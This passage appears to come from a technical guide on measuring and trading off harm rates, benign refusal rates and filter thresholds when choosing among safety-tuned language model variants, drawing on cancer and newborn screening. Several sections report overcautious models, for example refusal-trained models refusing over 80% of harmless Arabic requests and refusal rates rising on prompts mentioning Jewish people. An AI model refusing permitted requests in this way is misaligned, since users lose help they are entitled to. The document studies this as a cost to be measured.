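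GRAIL, which makes the multi-cancer test Galleri, funded the study. Five of the six authors are current or former GRAIL employees, and the sixth has taken fees for GRAIL-related work. The arithmetic is correct, but the size of the gap depends mostly on the assumed 11%. Ten tests that each wrongly flagged 0.05% of people would cause about as many false alarms as the multi-cancer test, though they would presumably find fewer than 412 cancers. The model also leaves out deaths, so it can't show which approach would save more lives. However, Madhavan and colleagues cite evidence from real patients that false alarms accumulate. In a large trial of screening for prostate, lung, colorectal and ovarian cancer, people who took several tests had at least a 50% chance of a false alarm within three years.

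Newborn screening shows that when diseases are very rare, most positive results can be false alarms even if the test is accurate. Laboratories in Lombardy, in northern Italy, test a few drops of blood from each baby's heel for more than 40 disorders of metabolism. Berardo, Vasco and colleagues (2025), in *Expanded Newborn Screening in Italy*, report on 343,507 babies born from 2016 to 2020. The laboratories referred 1,414 of them to specialists, who found one of the disorders in 206. The other 1,208, or 85%, had none. Across the whole panel, the screening missed only three affected babies and wrongly flagged just 0.35% of healthy ones. Most referrals were still false alarms because only about one baby in 1,640 had a disorder.

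Some of those 1,208 babies were ill. One had ethylmalonic encephalopathy, a serious disease that the panel leaves out because of its poor prognosis, so Berardo and colleagues counted the result as a false positive. Similarly, if a safety test's harmless set includes a request that is harmful in a way no category covers, a variant's refusal of that request counts as an error.

Laboratories can remove many false alarms without calling the family back by running a second, more specific test on the same dried blood spot. Gavrilov, Piazza and colleagues (2020), in *The Combined Impact of CLIR Post-Analytical Tools and Second Tier Testing*, describe one they developed at the Mayo Clinic for a group of related disorders. About 1% of newborns need it, and only about 5% of those have an abnormal second result, so the rest need no follow-up. Rechecking can also miss true cases. One of the three babies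 missed in Lombardy had an abnormal first sample and a normal repeat.

When a developer attaches a separate filter for each kind of harm, the harmless requests they block add up. Ten filters that each block 1% of harmless requests could together block almost 10%, even though each looks acceptable by itself. The total may well be lower, because some requests could trip several filters at once, as a nurse's question about overdoses might trip those for drugs and self-harm. The developer can measure the total only by running all the filters together on the same harmless requests. A slower model could reread whatever the filters flag, but it might release some harmful requests that they had caught.

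### The NHS-Galleri trial

Two ways of adding up the same set of cancers can give different answers. This happened in NHS-Galleri, the first randomised trial of a multi-cancer blood test to report results. More than 142,000 people in England aged 50 to 77, without symptoms, gave blood three times, about a year apart. Half had their blood tested with Galleri in addition to the usual screening, and the other half had only the usual screening.

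Doctors stage most cancers from I (small and local) to IV (spread to distant parts of the body). The researchers expected earlier detection to reduce diagnoses at stages III and IV. They chose the combined number of diagnoses at those two stages, across 12 kinds of cancer, as the primary endpoint, the measure they would use to judge the trial.

The rate of late-stage diagnoses did not fall in the NHS-Galleri trial. In the full results, presented in May 2026, it was 1.03 times as high in the Galleri group as in the control group, with a 95% interval of 0.92 to 1.14, according to LabMedica's *GRAIL Presents Full Results from NHS-Galleri Trial at ASCO 2026* (2026). But stage IV diagnoses, which the researchers had named in advance as a secondary endpoint, did fall. The trial's website, NHS-Galleri, reports 9% fewer in the first round of testing, 22% fewer in the second and 26% fewer in the third.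 The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint* gives a reduction of 14% over the whole trial. Stage III diagnoses rose, especially in the first round.

Charles Swanton, who co-led the trial, argues that the stage IV result matters because "for many cancers there is a real gulf in outlook" between stage IV and earlier stages. If a test finds a cancer at stage III that would otherwise have been found at stage IV, the patient may have a chance of a cure, but the combined count stays the same. The first round of any screening programme also finds cancers that have been growing unnoticed for years, which could explain the extra stage III cases. On this view, the combined endpoint was a poor measure of what the test does, and the effect grew over three rounds, as one would expect if the test works.

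The argument for the primary endpoint is that the researchers chose it before they had results. A trial with several secondary measures has a good chance of doing well on one of them by luck, and naming them in advance only partly protects against that. Richard Houlston of the Institute of Cancer Research in London said that the researchers had presented their findings "far more positively than the overall results justify", according to Ground News' *NHS trial of blood test offers 'genuine hope'*. Doctors also diagnosed more cancers in the Galleri group, 3,637 against 3,400, and nobody knows yet how many of the extra cancers would have caused illness. *Grail multicancer early detection test did not significantly reduce Stage III* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published the trial in September with an editorial calling the test unready for population-wide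 screening.

Part of this dispute is about weights. The combined endpoint counts a stage III cancer as exactly as bad as a stage IV cancer, while the stage IV endpoint gives stage III no weight at all. Most patients would probably put it somewhere in between. Suppose, as a rough guess, that the two stages were equally common in the control group, with 50 cases of each. A 14% fall in stage IV leaves 43 cases, and a total of 103 then means 60 cases at stage III. If a stage III cancer counts for v of a stage IV cancer, the two groups come out equal when

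60v + 43 = 50v + 50

which gives v = 0.7. The Galleri group did better if a stage III cancer is less than 70% as bad as a stage IV one, and worse if it is more. The researchers could have estimated v from survival figures before the trial began. To choose it now would let either side pick the value that suits its case, so the trial has to count as having missed its goal. The stage IV result is still a good reason to keep following the participants.

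Cancer stage is only a stand-in for what patients care about. One specialist quoted by POZ said that preventing deaths from cancer "is the ultimate goal of screening", and the researchers plan to examine deaths in a few years. They may then be able to tell which endpoint was the better guide. A model developer can't expect similar evidence, because nobody follows up what users do with harmful answers, so it has to defend the weights it gives to harm categories by argument alone.

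### Four sets of weights

The broad harm rate is the same kind of weighted average as the one over blatant and disguised requests, but taken over categories:

H = Σ wₖhₖ

The combined figure is a weighted average of a variant's harm rates in each category, with weights that add up to 1. A team can weight the categories equally, by the number of test prompts in each, by how common each kind of request is in use, or by how much damage a harmful answer would do.

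Weighting categories by prompt count, as in the Mistral study, requires no decision but leaves the weights to whoever wrote the test. Equal weighting depends on how finely the test divides harms into categories, though it looks more neutral. Splitting cybercrime into malware and phishing would double its weight even if the models' answers stayed the same.

Prevalence weights turn H into an estimate of how often harmful requests in real use will get harmful answers. They treat an insult and a recipe for nerve gas as equally bad. Severity weights correct for that, but used alone they ignore how rarely anyone asks for nerve gas. Multiplying the two gives something close to expected harm. If p is a category's share of harmful requests and s is the damage done by one harmful answer, then

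wₖ = pₖsₖ / Σ pⱼsⱼ

The comparison between the two leading harassment-tuned variants in the Mistral study depends heavily on this choice. In the table below, a positive gap means the Virtuous variant had the higher harm rate. The gaps and prompt shares come from Del Pinal and colleagues, but the last two columns are invented.

| Category | Virtuous minus Consequentialist, in points | Share of test prompts | Share of harmful requests in use | Severity |
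|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | +12.4 | 17.5% | 2% | 10 |
| Cybercrime | +13.1 | 21.7% | 8% | 3 |
| Harassment | −1.9 | 8.8% | 15% | 1 |
| General harm | −3.4 | 7.5% | 10% | 1 |
| Illegal acts | +4.9 | 22.1% | 15% | 2 |
| Misinformation | −9.6 | 22.5% | 50% | 1 |

These weights give the following broad harm rates, in percent:

| Weights | Virtuous | Consequentialist |
|---|---|---|
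| Prompt count | 22.0 | 18.5 |
| Equal categories | 18.6 | 16.0 |
| Invented prevalence | 11.5 | 14.9 |
| Invented prevalence × severity | 18.8 | 17.7 |

The Consequentialist variant leads under both simple schemes. The Virtuous variant leads when half of all harmful requests concern misinformation, and the Consequentialist variant leads again when the weighting includes severity. That last result depends on the severity score of 10 for chemical and biological answers. If that score were below about 3.3 and the other severities were unchanged, the Virtuous variant would lead.

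Misinformation decides most of this, because it is the only common category in which the Virtuous variant does much better. Let m be its share of the mix, and keep the other five categories in the proportions of the test. Across those five, the Virtuous variant's harm rate is 7.3 points higher, so the two variants are equal when

7.3 × (1 − m) = 9.6 × m

which makes m about 43%. If the other five categories count equally, the figure is 34%. Harassment, the category that the team was tuning against, has far less influence. It would have to make up about 68% of the mix before the Virtuous variant's advantage there gave it the lower overall rate.

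The 34% figure shows how fragile equal weighting is. Del Pinal and colleagues describe the misinformation category as covering false claims, propaganda and election fraud narratives. Suppose HarmBench had listed these as three categories, and each variant's rate had been the same in all three. Misinformation would then have three-eighths of the weight, and the Virtuous variant would lead, 16.3% to 16.7%.

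These crossing points are uncertain because the test is too small to distinguish the two variants overall. Even if all 1,200 answers from each variant were independent, the 95% range for the 43% figure would run from about 24% to 68%. If each prompt counted only once, an unpaired comparison couldn't distinguish the variants even on a test made up entirely of misinformation prompts. A team choosing between these two variants would therefore learn more from extra prompts than from better category weights.

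One objection to severity weights is that nobody can say how many insults equal one bomb recipe, but a team that uses equal weights has also chosen a ratio, of one to one. A more practical difficulty is that severity varies within a category. One of HarmBench's chemical and biological prompts is about where to buy party drugs, and a category weight meant for weapons would count an answer to it ten times as heavily as a harassing message. Grading the severity of each prompt is therefore safer than grading each category.

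### Prevalence and severity in published benchmarks

Few safety benchmarks use either kind of weight. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them. In 79%, the main or only measure was a pass-or-fail rate. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those justified their levels with earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. The other 22 relied on their developers' judgement or a language model's ratings, or gave no reason.

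To bring in prevalence, the reviewers propose this formula:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The example applies the formula to refusal rates from AIR 2024, a benchmark built on government regulations and company policies, and prevalences from *WildChat* (2024), a collection of about a million real exchanges with ChatGPT. The model is Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current models. The table gives each result as the number of requests per 10,000 that fall in the category and would not be refused by the model. The printed results for violence and sexual content don't follow from the formula.

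| Category | Refusal rate, as printed | Prevalence | Result, as printed | Formula applied to the printed row | Corrected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 0.14% | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Violence | 80.6% | 0.79% | 115 | 15 | 12 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 12 | 90 | 115 |

An appendix to the same paper gives the refusal rates reversed, 84.8% for violence and 80.6% for sexual content, and with those rates the formula produces the corrected column. The main table evidently swapped the refusal rates and results of these two rows but not the prevalences. The mistake could mislead anyone who uses the table to set priorities, because it makes violence look like the larger source of exposure by a factor of ten, when sexual content is actually the larger source. The paper's general point still holds, since refusal rates between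 80% and 98% correspond to exposures that differ about a thousandfold.

Yu and colleagues add that their method preserves the ranking of models. This is true within one category, where every model's failure rate is multiplied by the same number, but adding the categories together can change the ranking. In an example from their appendix, Claude 3 Opus refused 85.1% of requests and the small Llama 3 8B refused 82.9%, averaged equally over four categories, so Opus looks slightly safer. But when the categories are weighted by prevalence, Opus would fail to refuse about 200 requests per 10,000 and Llama 137. The order reverses because sexual content has 86% of the total weight and Llama refused more of it (80.2% against 68.8%). The Mistral pair showed the same reversal, but this example uses real prevalences instead of invented ones.

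Those prevalences are uncertain, though. *WildChat* reports that one automatic classifier flagged 8.12% of users' messages as toxic and another flagged 6.05%, but both flagged only 3.73%. A team could therefore get quite different weights by changing the classifier. A message that a classifier flags as sexual may also be nothing like the forbidden requests in AIR 2024, so the formula may multiply a failure rate for one kind of request by the frequency of another. The formula also treats everything short of a refusal as a failure, including answers that AIR 2024 scores as ambiguous.

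The reviewers' own benchmark, on mental-health conversations with American teenagers, also weights harm by the number of users. For suicide attempts that result in injury, the reviewers estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol carries about 14 times the potential harm of Claude Sonnet 5. Both models gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time, but the reviewers assumed that ChatGPT reaches 59% of these teenagers and Claude 3%. An estimate like this could help a regulator decide which company to look at first, but it doesn't help a developer choose between variants, since whichever one it releases will have the same users.

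That benchmark offers a reasonable way to set severity weights. The reviewers started from a clinical scale with four levels of urgency, from no action needed to immediate action, and asked experts how far apart the levels were. Their answers gave weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, so the most urgent level counts ten times as much as the mildest one that needs any attention. If the levels had simply been numbered 0 to 3, it would count only three times as much.

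When a harm has a financial cost, its severity can be expressed in money. Yu and colleagues estimate what copyright failures might cost a platform with 3.65 million queries a year. They multiply that volume by a failure rate of 0.6%, the share of queries that attempt to cause such a failure (about 1%), the chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit (0.2%) and a typical court award of $31,591. The result is about $14,000 a year, which they round to $10,000. They present it only as an order-of-magnitude estimate, partly because the 1% covers attempts to get around a model's safeguards for any purpose, not just copyright infringement.

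The typical award is a poor choice for this sum, however, because it is the midpoint of the awards on a logarithmic scale and a few awards run into the millions. If the awards follow a bell curve on that scale, with the spread that the reviewers report, the average award is about $400,000, and the expected cost is about 13 times the estimate based on the typical award. Severity weights for harm categories can have the same error. A team that rates each category by its typical harmful answer will give too little weight to categories in which most answers do minor damage and a few do a great deal.

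## Counting refusals of harmless requests and setting thresholds

A variant that refuses every request has perfect target and broad harm rates, but nobody can use it. Training can produce nearly this result. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) trained five Arabic-capable models only on refusals of harmful requests. Llama-3-8B initially refused 79.9% of harmful requests and 10.4% of harmless ones, and after ten training steps it refused 100% of both. By step 30, all five models refused more than 80% of harmless requests.

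Milder versions of the problem are easier to miss. When the team trained another of the models, ALLaM, on a mix of helpful examples and refusals, an early checkpoint refused 98.2% of harmful requests and a later one refused 92.4%. The early checkpoint looks better on harmful requests alone, but it also refused 39.9% of harmless requests, about twice the later one's 19.5%.

### Safety as a single dial

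Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between benign refusal rates and harm rates across their 21 models, and they conclude that safety has two dimensions that no single number can summarise. A variant's benign refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to its harm rate, contrary to the view that making a model safer simply means fewer harmful answers and more needless refusals.

However, the correlation depends heavily on one model, Airavata-7B, which refused far more of OR-Bench's harmless requests than any other model and also gave many harmful answers. Recalculated from the published OR-Bench rates, which cover 22 models, the correlation is −0.02 with Airavata and −0.38 without it. Among the other models, those that refuse more harmless requests may therefore tend to give fewer harmful answers, though with so few models this could be chance.

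Even a correlation of −0.38 would leave most of the variation in harm unexplained. Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-32B both refused fewer than 0.2% of the harmless requests, but Mistral gave unsafe answers to 13.8% of the harmful requests, while Qwen gave no unsafe answers.

Benign refusal is easier to measure than harm. Al Hasan and Biswas had two judge models label every answer, and the judges' refusal rates for the models correlated at 0.990, compared with 0.356 for harmful compliance. However, the benign refusal rate depends heavily on which harmless requests are used. Airavata refused 40.7% of those in OR-Bench, but only 1.6% in XSTest and 0.6% in BOLD, a set of prompts based on Wikipedia. Benign refusal rates are as prone to spectrum bias as harm rates, so the harmless test set also needs to resemble real use.

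Refusal rates can also vary with the group a prompt mentions, which an average doesn't show. On ToxiGen, a test of hate speech, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who said they were proud to be Jewish. A team tuning against harassment should especially check refusal rates by group, because its training examples are likely to mention the same groups.

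### A filter with a movable threshold

A filter that gives each request a score has a true ROC curve, whereas separately trained variants give only scattered points. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) built such a filter in *Reading, Not Manipulating* for two models that take pictures as well as text. These models send each piece of input through a few of their many sub-networks, chosen by a set of scores. Before the model begins to answer, the filter uses those scores to estimate the probability that the request is unsafe. If the probability reaches a threshold, the user gets a fixed refusal. The developer can move the threshold without retraining anything.

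To find the best threshold, consider lowering it slightly. This catches an extra share Δs of harmful requests and blocks an extra share Δf of harmless ones. If π is the prevalence of harmful requests, then among N requests the change prevents πNΔs misses and adds (1 − π)NΔf false alarms. It is worth making as long as

πΔs × (cost of a miss) > (1 − π)Δf × (cost of a false alarm)

or, rearranged,

Δs / Δf > [(1 − π) / π] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

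The left side is the slope of the ROC curve. On a well-behaved curve, the slope falls as the threshold is lowered, because the filter catches the most obvious cases first. The best threshold is where the slope equals the right side. *Deciding on Interferon-Free Treatment for Chronic Hepatitis C* uses this rule to choose cut-offs for a liver-stiffness test.

A team comparing only a few thresholds can add up the errors at each one, weighted by how bad they are, as *Bayesian Receiver Operating Characteristic Estimation of Multiple Tests* does for tuberculosis tests in cattle. The example below uses an invented filter and assumes that one miss is as bad as 50 false alarms. The last two columns give the weighted total per 100,000 requests, measured in false alarms.

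| Threshold | Harmful caught | Harmless blocked | Slope from row above | Cost at 1% prevalence | Cost at 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 0% | | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.95 | 40% | 0.2% | 200 | 30,198 | 3,200 |
| 0.8 | 60% | 1% | 25 | 20,990 | 2,999 |
| 0.6 | 75% | 3% | 7.5 | 15,470 | 4,247 |
| 0.4 | 85% | 7% | 2.5 | 14,430 | 7,743 |
| 0.2 | 94% | 14% | 1.3 | 16,860 | 14,286 |
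| 0.1 | 97% | 25% | 0.3 | 26,250 | 25,125 |

At 1% prevalence the required slope is 99 / 50, or about 2. The team should lower the threshold to 0.4 and stop, because the next step has a slope of only 1.3. At 0.1% prevalence the required slope is 999 / 50, or about 20, so the team should stop at 0.8. With the same filter and the same weighting of errors, the best setting blocks 1% of harmless requests instead of 7% when harmful requests are ten times rarer. A threshold of 0.4 would then be worse than no filter.

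### What Youden's index assumes

A common shortcut is to choose the threshold with the highest Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. In the invented table, that threshold is 0.2, where the index is 0.94 + 0.86 − 1 = 0.80. Much of the method's appeal is that it doesn't require knowing the prevalence or how bad each type of error is.

It assumes values for both all the same. The index is highest where the slope of the ROC curve is 1, and putting 1 into the slope formula gives

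cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm = (1 − π) / π

A team that uses the index treats a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm at 1% prevalence, and 999 times as bad at 0.1%. If a miss is really 50 times as bad, using the index at 0.1% prevalence makes the combined harm from misses and false alarms nearly three times what it would be with no filter.

Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, derived this result and noted that Youden had introduced the index in 1950 as one that "assumes false positives to be as undesirable as false negatives". The index gives the two errors equal weight only when half of the population has the disease. In Smits's example, with equal costs, the best of three cut-offs changes as prevalence rises from 25% to 75%, but the index selects the same one at both prevalences.

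Smits still accepts the index for some screening, where a positive result only sends someone to a doctor. The equivalent for a language model would be a filter that passes flagged requests to a slower, more careful check instead of refusing them. False alarms then do little harm, so a low threshold makes sense.

When harmful requests are rare, a decision-maker needs at least a rough estimate of how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. Smits also suggests that knowing which error is worse is enough, but two teams that agree a miss is worse can need different thresholds. At 0.1% prevalence, a team that considers a miss 10 times as bad as a false alarm should set the invented filter's threshold at 0.95, and one that considers it 1,000 times as bad should set it at 0.2.

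If a filter's scores were accurate probabilities, a team could do without the curve. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* gives the underlying result, that ranking people by their probability of disease catches the most cases at any given false-alarm rate. The cheapest rule is then to refuse whenever the probability of harm exceeds

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

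which is 1/51, or about 2%, in the invented example. Prevalence drops out because an accurate probability already includes it.

Real filters often fall short of this. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, two of the best filters at telling safe from unsafe, gave less reliable probabilities than a rival. Some filters give so few intermediate scores that moving the threshold changes little. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a filter that reasons in words before giving its verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one. When the researchers allowed it to flag only 1% of harmless requests, it kept about a tenth of its sensitivity. When harms are rare, a filter has to flag very few harmless requests, so a team should compare filters at a strict limit like this one and not on their overall accuracy.

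### One budget for several categories

A developer may decide that it can tolerate a certain number of harmless refusals in total, and then has to divide them among filters for different kinds of harm. Let w be a category's weight, meaning how common its requests are times how much damage a harmful answer does, and let m be the slope of its filter's ROC curve at the current threshold. One more harmless refusal spent on that category prevents harm in proportion to w × m. If this product is larger for cybercrime than for harassment, the team can prevent more harm at no extra cost by raising the harassment threshold and lowering the cybercrime one. It has nothing left to gain when

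w₁m₁ = w₂m₂ = … = wₖmₖ

so that the last refusal spent in each category prevents the same amount of weighted harm. (The rule assumes that the filters block different harmless requests.)

A single threshold for every category usually breaks this rule. Suppose that 100,000 requests include 500 for harassment and 200 for cybercrime, and that a harmful cybercrime answer does five times as much damage. The filter learned mostly from harassment, so it gives harassment higher scores. These figures are invented:

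| Threshold | Harassment caught, of 500 | Harmless refused for harassment | Cybercrime caught, of 200 | Harmless refused for cybercrime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 300 | 100 | 30 | 20 |
| 0.7 | 400 | 300 | 60 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 450 | 800 | 90 | 200 |
| 0.3 | 480 | 1,800 | 140 | 700 |

If at most 1,000 harmless requests may be refused, a single threshold of 0.5 reaches that limit, with 800 refusals in harassment and 200 in cybercrime. It catches 90% of the harmful harassment requests but only 45% of the harmful cybercrime ones. In harassment, the last 500 refusals of harmless requests caught 50 more harmful ones worth one unit of harm each, or 0.1 units per refusal. Allowing another 500 in cybercrime would catch 50 more harmful requests worth five units each, or 0.5 units per refusal.

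The team should therefore use 0.7 for harassment and 0.3 for cybercrime. With these thresholds, the model also refuses 1,000 harmless requests, but the harm prevented rises from 900 units to 1,100. The last step in each category now prevents 0.5 units of harm per harmless request refused. However, the harm rate for harassment, the target category, doubles from 10% to 20%, so a team that looked only at harassment would reject the better setting.

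The severity estimate does not have to be exact. Each setting misses 160 harmful requests, so they would tie if the two kinds of answer were equally bad, and separate thresholds are better at any severity ratio above one.

Yang and colleagues found a similar imbalance between kinds of picture-and-text request. At a threshold of 0.4 on Qwen3-VL, their filter let through none of the requests in which both picture and text were unsafe, but 14.5% of those with an unsafe picture and innocent text. When they left this second kind out of the training data, 83.4% of these requests got through. Changing the threshold to catch more of them mostly meant refusing more harmless requests, while the other kinds stayed fairly easy to catch. A filter trained mainly on the target category will probably give harmful requests in other categories scores that are too low.

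### Tuning and filtering in Arabic

Zbib and colleagues also compared ways of moving a model from one operating point to another. They tested on 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful human-written requests, mostly in Modern Standard Arabic. They trained each model on various mixes of helpful examples and refusals, then kept the run that refused the fewest harmless requests while still refusing about 90% or more of harmful ones. They then gave that version either preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, or a ready-made filter, Llama Guard 3. Each cell gives the percentage of harmless requests refused, followed by the percentage of harmful requests refused.

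| Model | Original | Supervised tuning | Plus preference tuning | Plus filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 19.4 / 86.2 | 16.5 / 92.3 | 16.3 / 88.1 | 16.9 / 89.2 |
| Fanar | 28.8 / 74.7 | 14.0 / 90.0 | not comparable | 22.0 / 93.7 |
| Llama 8B | 10.6 / 79.6 | 22.0 / 92.8 | 31.3 / 96.2 | 18.5 / 89.9 |
| Qwen 3B | 9.5 / 71.1 | 22.6 / 92.8 | 17.9 / 86.1 | 14.8 / 82.4 |
| Qwen 7B | 8.3 / 69.9 | 18.6 / 92.4 | 13.7 / 89.5 | 11.6 / 86.9 |

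Supervised tuning improved both refusal rates for ALLaM and Fanar, so these rates give no reason to choose their original versions. The other three models refused more harmful and harmless requests alike. Supervised tuning raised d′, which measures how well refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones, for all five models, from between 1.2 and 2.1 to between 2.2 and 2.4. Neither preference tuning nor the filter then raised it by more than about 0.03, and in several cases it fell. This suggests that supervised tuning made the models better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones, while the later steps mostly changed how readily they refused.

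Preference tuning made Llama refuse more and the two Qwen models refuse less. Adding the filter after tuning lowered harmful refusals in four of the five models. A filter that only blocks requests cannot reduce refusals, so something else in the set-up must have contributed. The filter, Llama Guard 3, also doesn't officially support Arabic, so the last column is weak evidence about filters in general.

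The slope formula can help with the remaining choice. For Qwen 7B, the supervised version refuses 2.9 percentage points more of the harmful requests than the preference-tuned version and 4.9 points more of the harmless ones, which gives a slope of 0.59. If 1% of requests are harmful, the supervised version is the better choice only if a miss is at least 167 times as bad as a needless refusal. In a test set like this one, where about a tenth of requests are harmful, that threshold falls to 15 times.

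Raising the required refusal rate for harmful requests from 90% to 95% increased refusals of harmless requests by between 7.8 and 23.4 percentage points, and no tested version of Fanar reached 95%.

This study counts any answer that isn't a refusal as a "miss", which overstates the harm. Human reviewers read 44 such answers to harmful requests and judged 25 of them harmful. Nine were partial refusals that leaked something, six were confused, and four redirected the user safely. The automatic judge also miscounted refusals. On a balanced sample, it labeled 16.7% of answers to harmless requests and 82.0% of answers to harmful ones as refusals, while the reviewers labeled 23.3% and 76.7%. A version that just meets a 90% target by the judge's count may therefore fall short by a human count.

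The operating points also depended on the script in which requests were written. In Arabizi, Arabic written in Latin letters and numerals, the tuned models refused between 34.8% and 88.6% of harmful requests, so none reached the 90% target.

### Why thresholds need setting for each model

The same filter threshold can raise refusals of safe requests more on one model than on another. Yang and colleagues used a threshold of 0.4 on both of their models. Each model refused 3% of safe requests without the filter, but with it Qwen3-VL refused 5.5% and Kimi-VL refused 12%.

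Zbib and colleagues scored requests by how far a model's activations pointed in the direction associated with refusal. Each model has its own scale, so the thresholds they chose ranged from 0.38 for Llama to 61.6 for Fanar. They set each threshold on separate calibration requests, but the share of harmless test requests refused still ranged from 6.4% for Qwen 7B to 27.5% for ALLaM. A team choosing among models therefore has to set a threshold for each one and also check the result on requests like those it expects.

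*RISA* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses two thresholds for each model. Its system scores the request after the model responds. If the model answered but the score is above the upper threshold, the system substitutes a refusal. If the model refused but the score is below the lower threshold, the system prompts it to try again. For a 5% allowed error rate on each side, the thresholds were 0.39 and 0.63 for Qwen2.5-3B, and 0.57 and 0.69 for Llama-3.2-3B.

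The system raised refusals of harmful requests by 12 to 44 points across three models and three test sets, but it also raised refusals of XSTest's harmless requests by 3 to 10 points. In a separate sweep, raising the upper threshold from 0.70 to 0.95 cut refusals of harmful requests on the Do-Not-Answer test set by 10 to 17 points, depending on the model.

None of these studies compared sibling variants, whose scores may be more alike. But safety tuning changes the activations that such filters use, so a team should recalibrate the filter for each variant before comparing them. Otherwise a variant could look worse merely because its filter used a threshold set for another variant.

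### Safe completion

Moving a threshold cannot help much with a request that might come from either a student or an attacker, because refusing it fails the student and answering it fully helps the attacker. Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, gives the model more options. Yuan and colleagues first trained the model on examples of three responses: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. They then trained it with a reward that combined safety and helpfulness. In their controlled comparison, the resulting variant had a better operating point than a refusal-trained one.

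Its remaining failures were also milder. Human reviewers rated a third fewer of its replies clearly unsafe. On 620 requests related to biological risks, a grading model judged 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers to be moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. o3 is an earlier model that OpenAI had trained to refuse, but the two models differ in much more than safety training, so the controlled comparison is better evidence that the method itself reduces severity.

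A filter's threshold should be higher when its misses do less harm. In the invented example at 1% prevalence, if the average miss were half as bad, the required slope would double to about 4. The best threshold would rise from 0.4 to 0.6, and the filter would block 3% of harmless requests instead of 7%.

Later work casts doubt on one part of OpenAI's method, which is giving general answers to ambiguous requests. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote 115 sets of requests, each with a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task, and tested 20 models on them. General answers to the ambiguous requests were often still unsafe, because an explanation without steps can reveal a weak point or a mechanism. Models did much better when they recast the request as a safer task and answered that in detail. Offering alternatives, which OpenAI's method also encourages,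 therefore seems safer than answering the original request vaguely.

Uppaal and colleagues also found that models with similar average safety differed in how often they handled all three versions of a task safely. Models were most consistent on hate and harassment and on physical harm, and least consistent on hazardous substances and privacy. A team that tuned a model against harassment and tested it only on harassment would be testing one of the categories where models are most consistently safe. The study did not isolate the effect of the training method, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both helped build the test and graded the answers.

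Counting refusals alone doesn't work for variants that may answer a request in part instead of refusing it. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology requests with both legitimate and dangerous uses, and found two groups of models with similar refusal rates. In one group, the typical model answered 19.1% of these requests only in part, and about a third of those partial answers cited a safety concern. DeepSeek R1 gave 85 partial answers but never refused outright, so a refusal count would have recorded no caution. A team comparing such variants needs a judge that scores partial answers for both harm and usefulness.

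## Choosing a variant

A team should fix its decision rule and category weights before it sees any results. It then discards dominated variants, applies any hard limits, compares the remaining variants under one stated rule, and checks how easily the choice could change.

The two leading harassment-tuned Mistral variants, Virtuous and Consequentialist, serve as the worked example. They are statistically tied, so the calculations show how each rule works but cannot establish which variant is safer. The broad harm rate used so far includes harassment, so a team that weighs it against the target rate counts harassment twice. Without the 21 harassment requests, the broad rate is 24.0% for Virtuous and 20.0% for Consequentialist.

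### Dominated variants and ceilings

Of the twelve variants that Del Pinal and colleagues trained, only four are undominated across the six categories. Their harm rates, in percent, are:

| Variant | Chemical and biological | Cybercrime | Harassment | General harm | Illegal acts | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous, broad | 8.6 | 5.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| Deontological, broad | 7.6 | 11.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 7.2 | 3.0 |
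| Virtuous, illegal-tuned | 8.1 | 13.8 | 0.0 | 6.7 | 7.2 | 13.3 |
| Deontological, illegal-tuned | 4.8 | 10.4 | 8.6 | 11.1 | 9.8 | 15.2 |

The broad Virtuous variant has the same harm rate on harassment as the harassment-tuned Virtuous variant and lower rates in the other five categories. It also has lower rates than the harassment-tuned Consequentialist variant in all six categories. A team choosing among all twelve candidates on harm rates would therefore reject both variants in the worked example. The example assumes a team that trained only on harassment and has no broad variant.

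Tiny differences can keep a variant on the list. The illegal-tuned Virtuous variant stays on it because it gave one fewer harmful answer than the broad variant on chemical and biological requests and one fewer on harassment, even though it gave 63 more across the other four categories. A team that counts statistically insignificant differences as ties would discard it.

A ceiling is the highest harm rate that a team will accept in a category, however well a variant does in other categories. It suits harms too severe for any improvement on harassment to offset. A ceiling of 10% on chemical and biological harm rejects both harassment-tuned variants, at 44.3% and 31.9%, while the broad Virtuous variant passes at 8.6%. A ceiling can also rule out every variant, in which case the team releases nothing yet, whereas a ranking always puts one variant first, even if all of them are bad.

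The pass at 8.6% is weak evidence that the true rate is below the 10% ceiling. It comes from 18 harmful answers to 42 prompts asked five times each, and even if all 210 answers were independent, the one-sided 95% upper limit would be about 12.5%. Showing that a true rate of 8.6% is below 10% would take roughly 2,700 independent prompts, whereas a true rate of 5% would take about 180. For a ceiling of 1%, a variant would have to answer 299 independent prompts without a failure.

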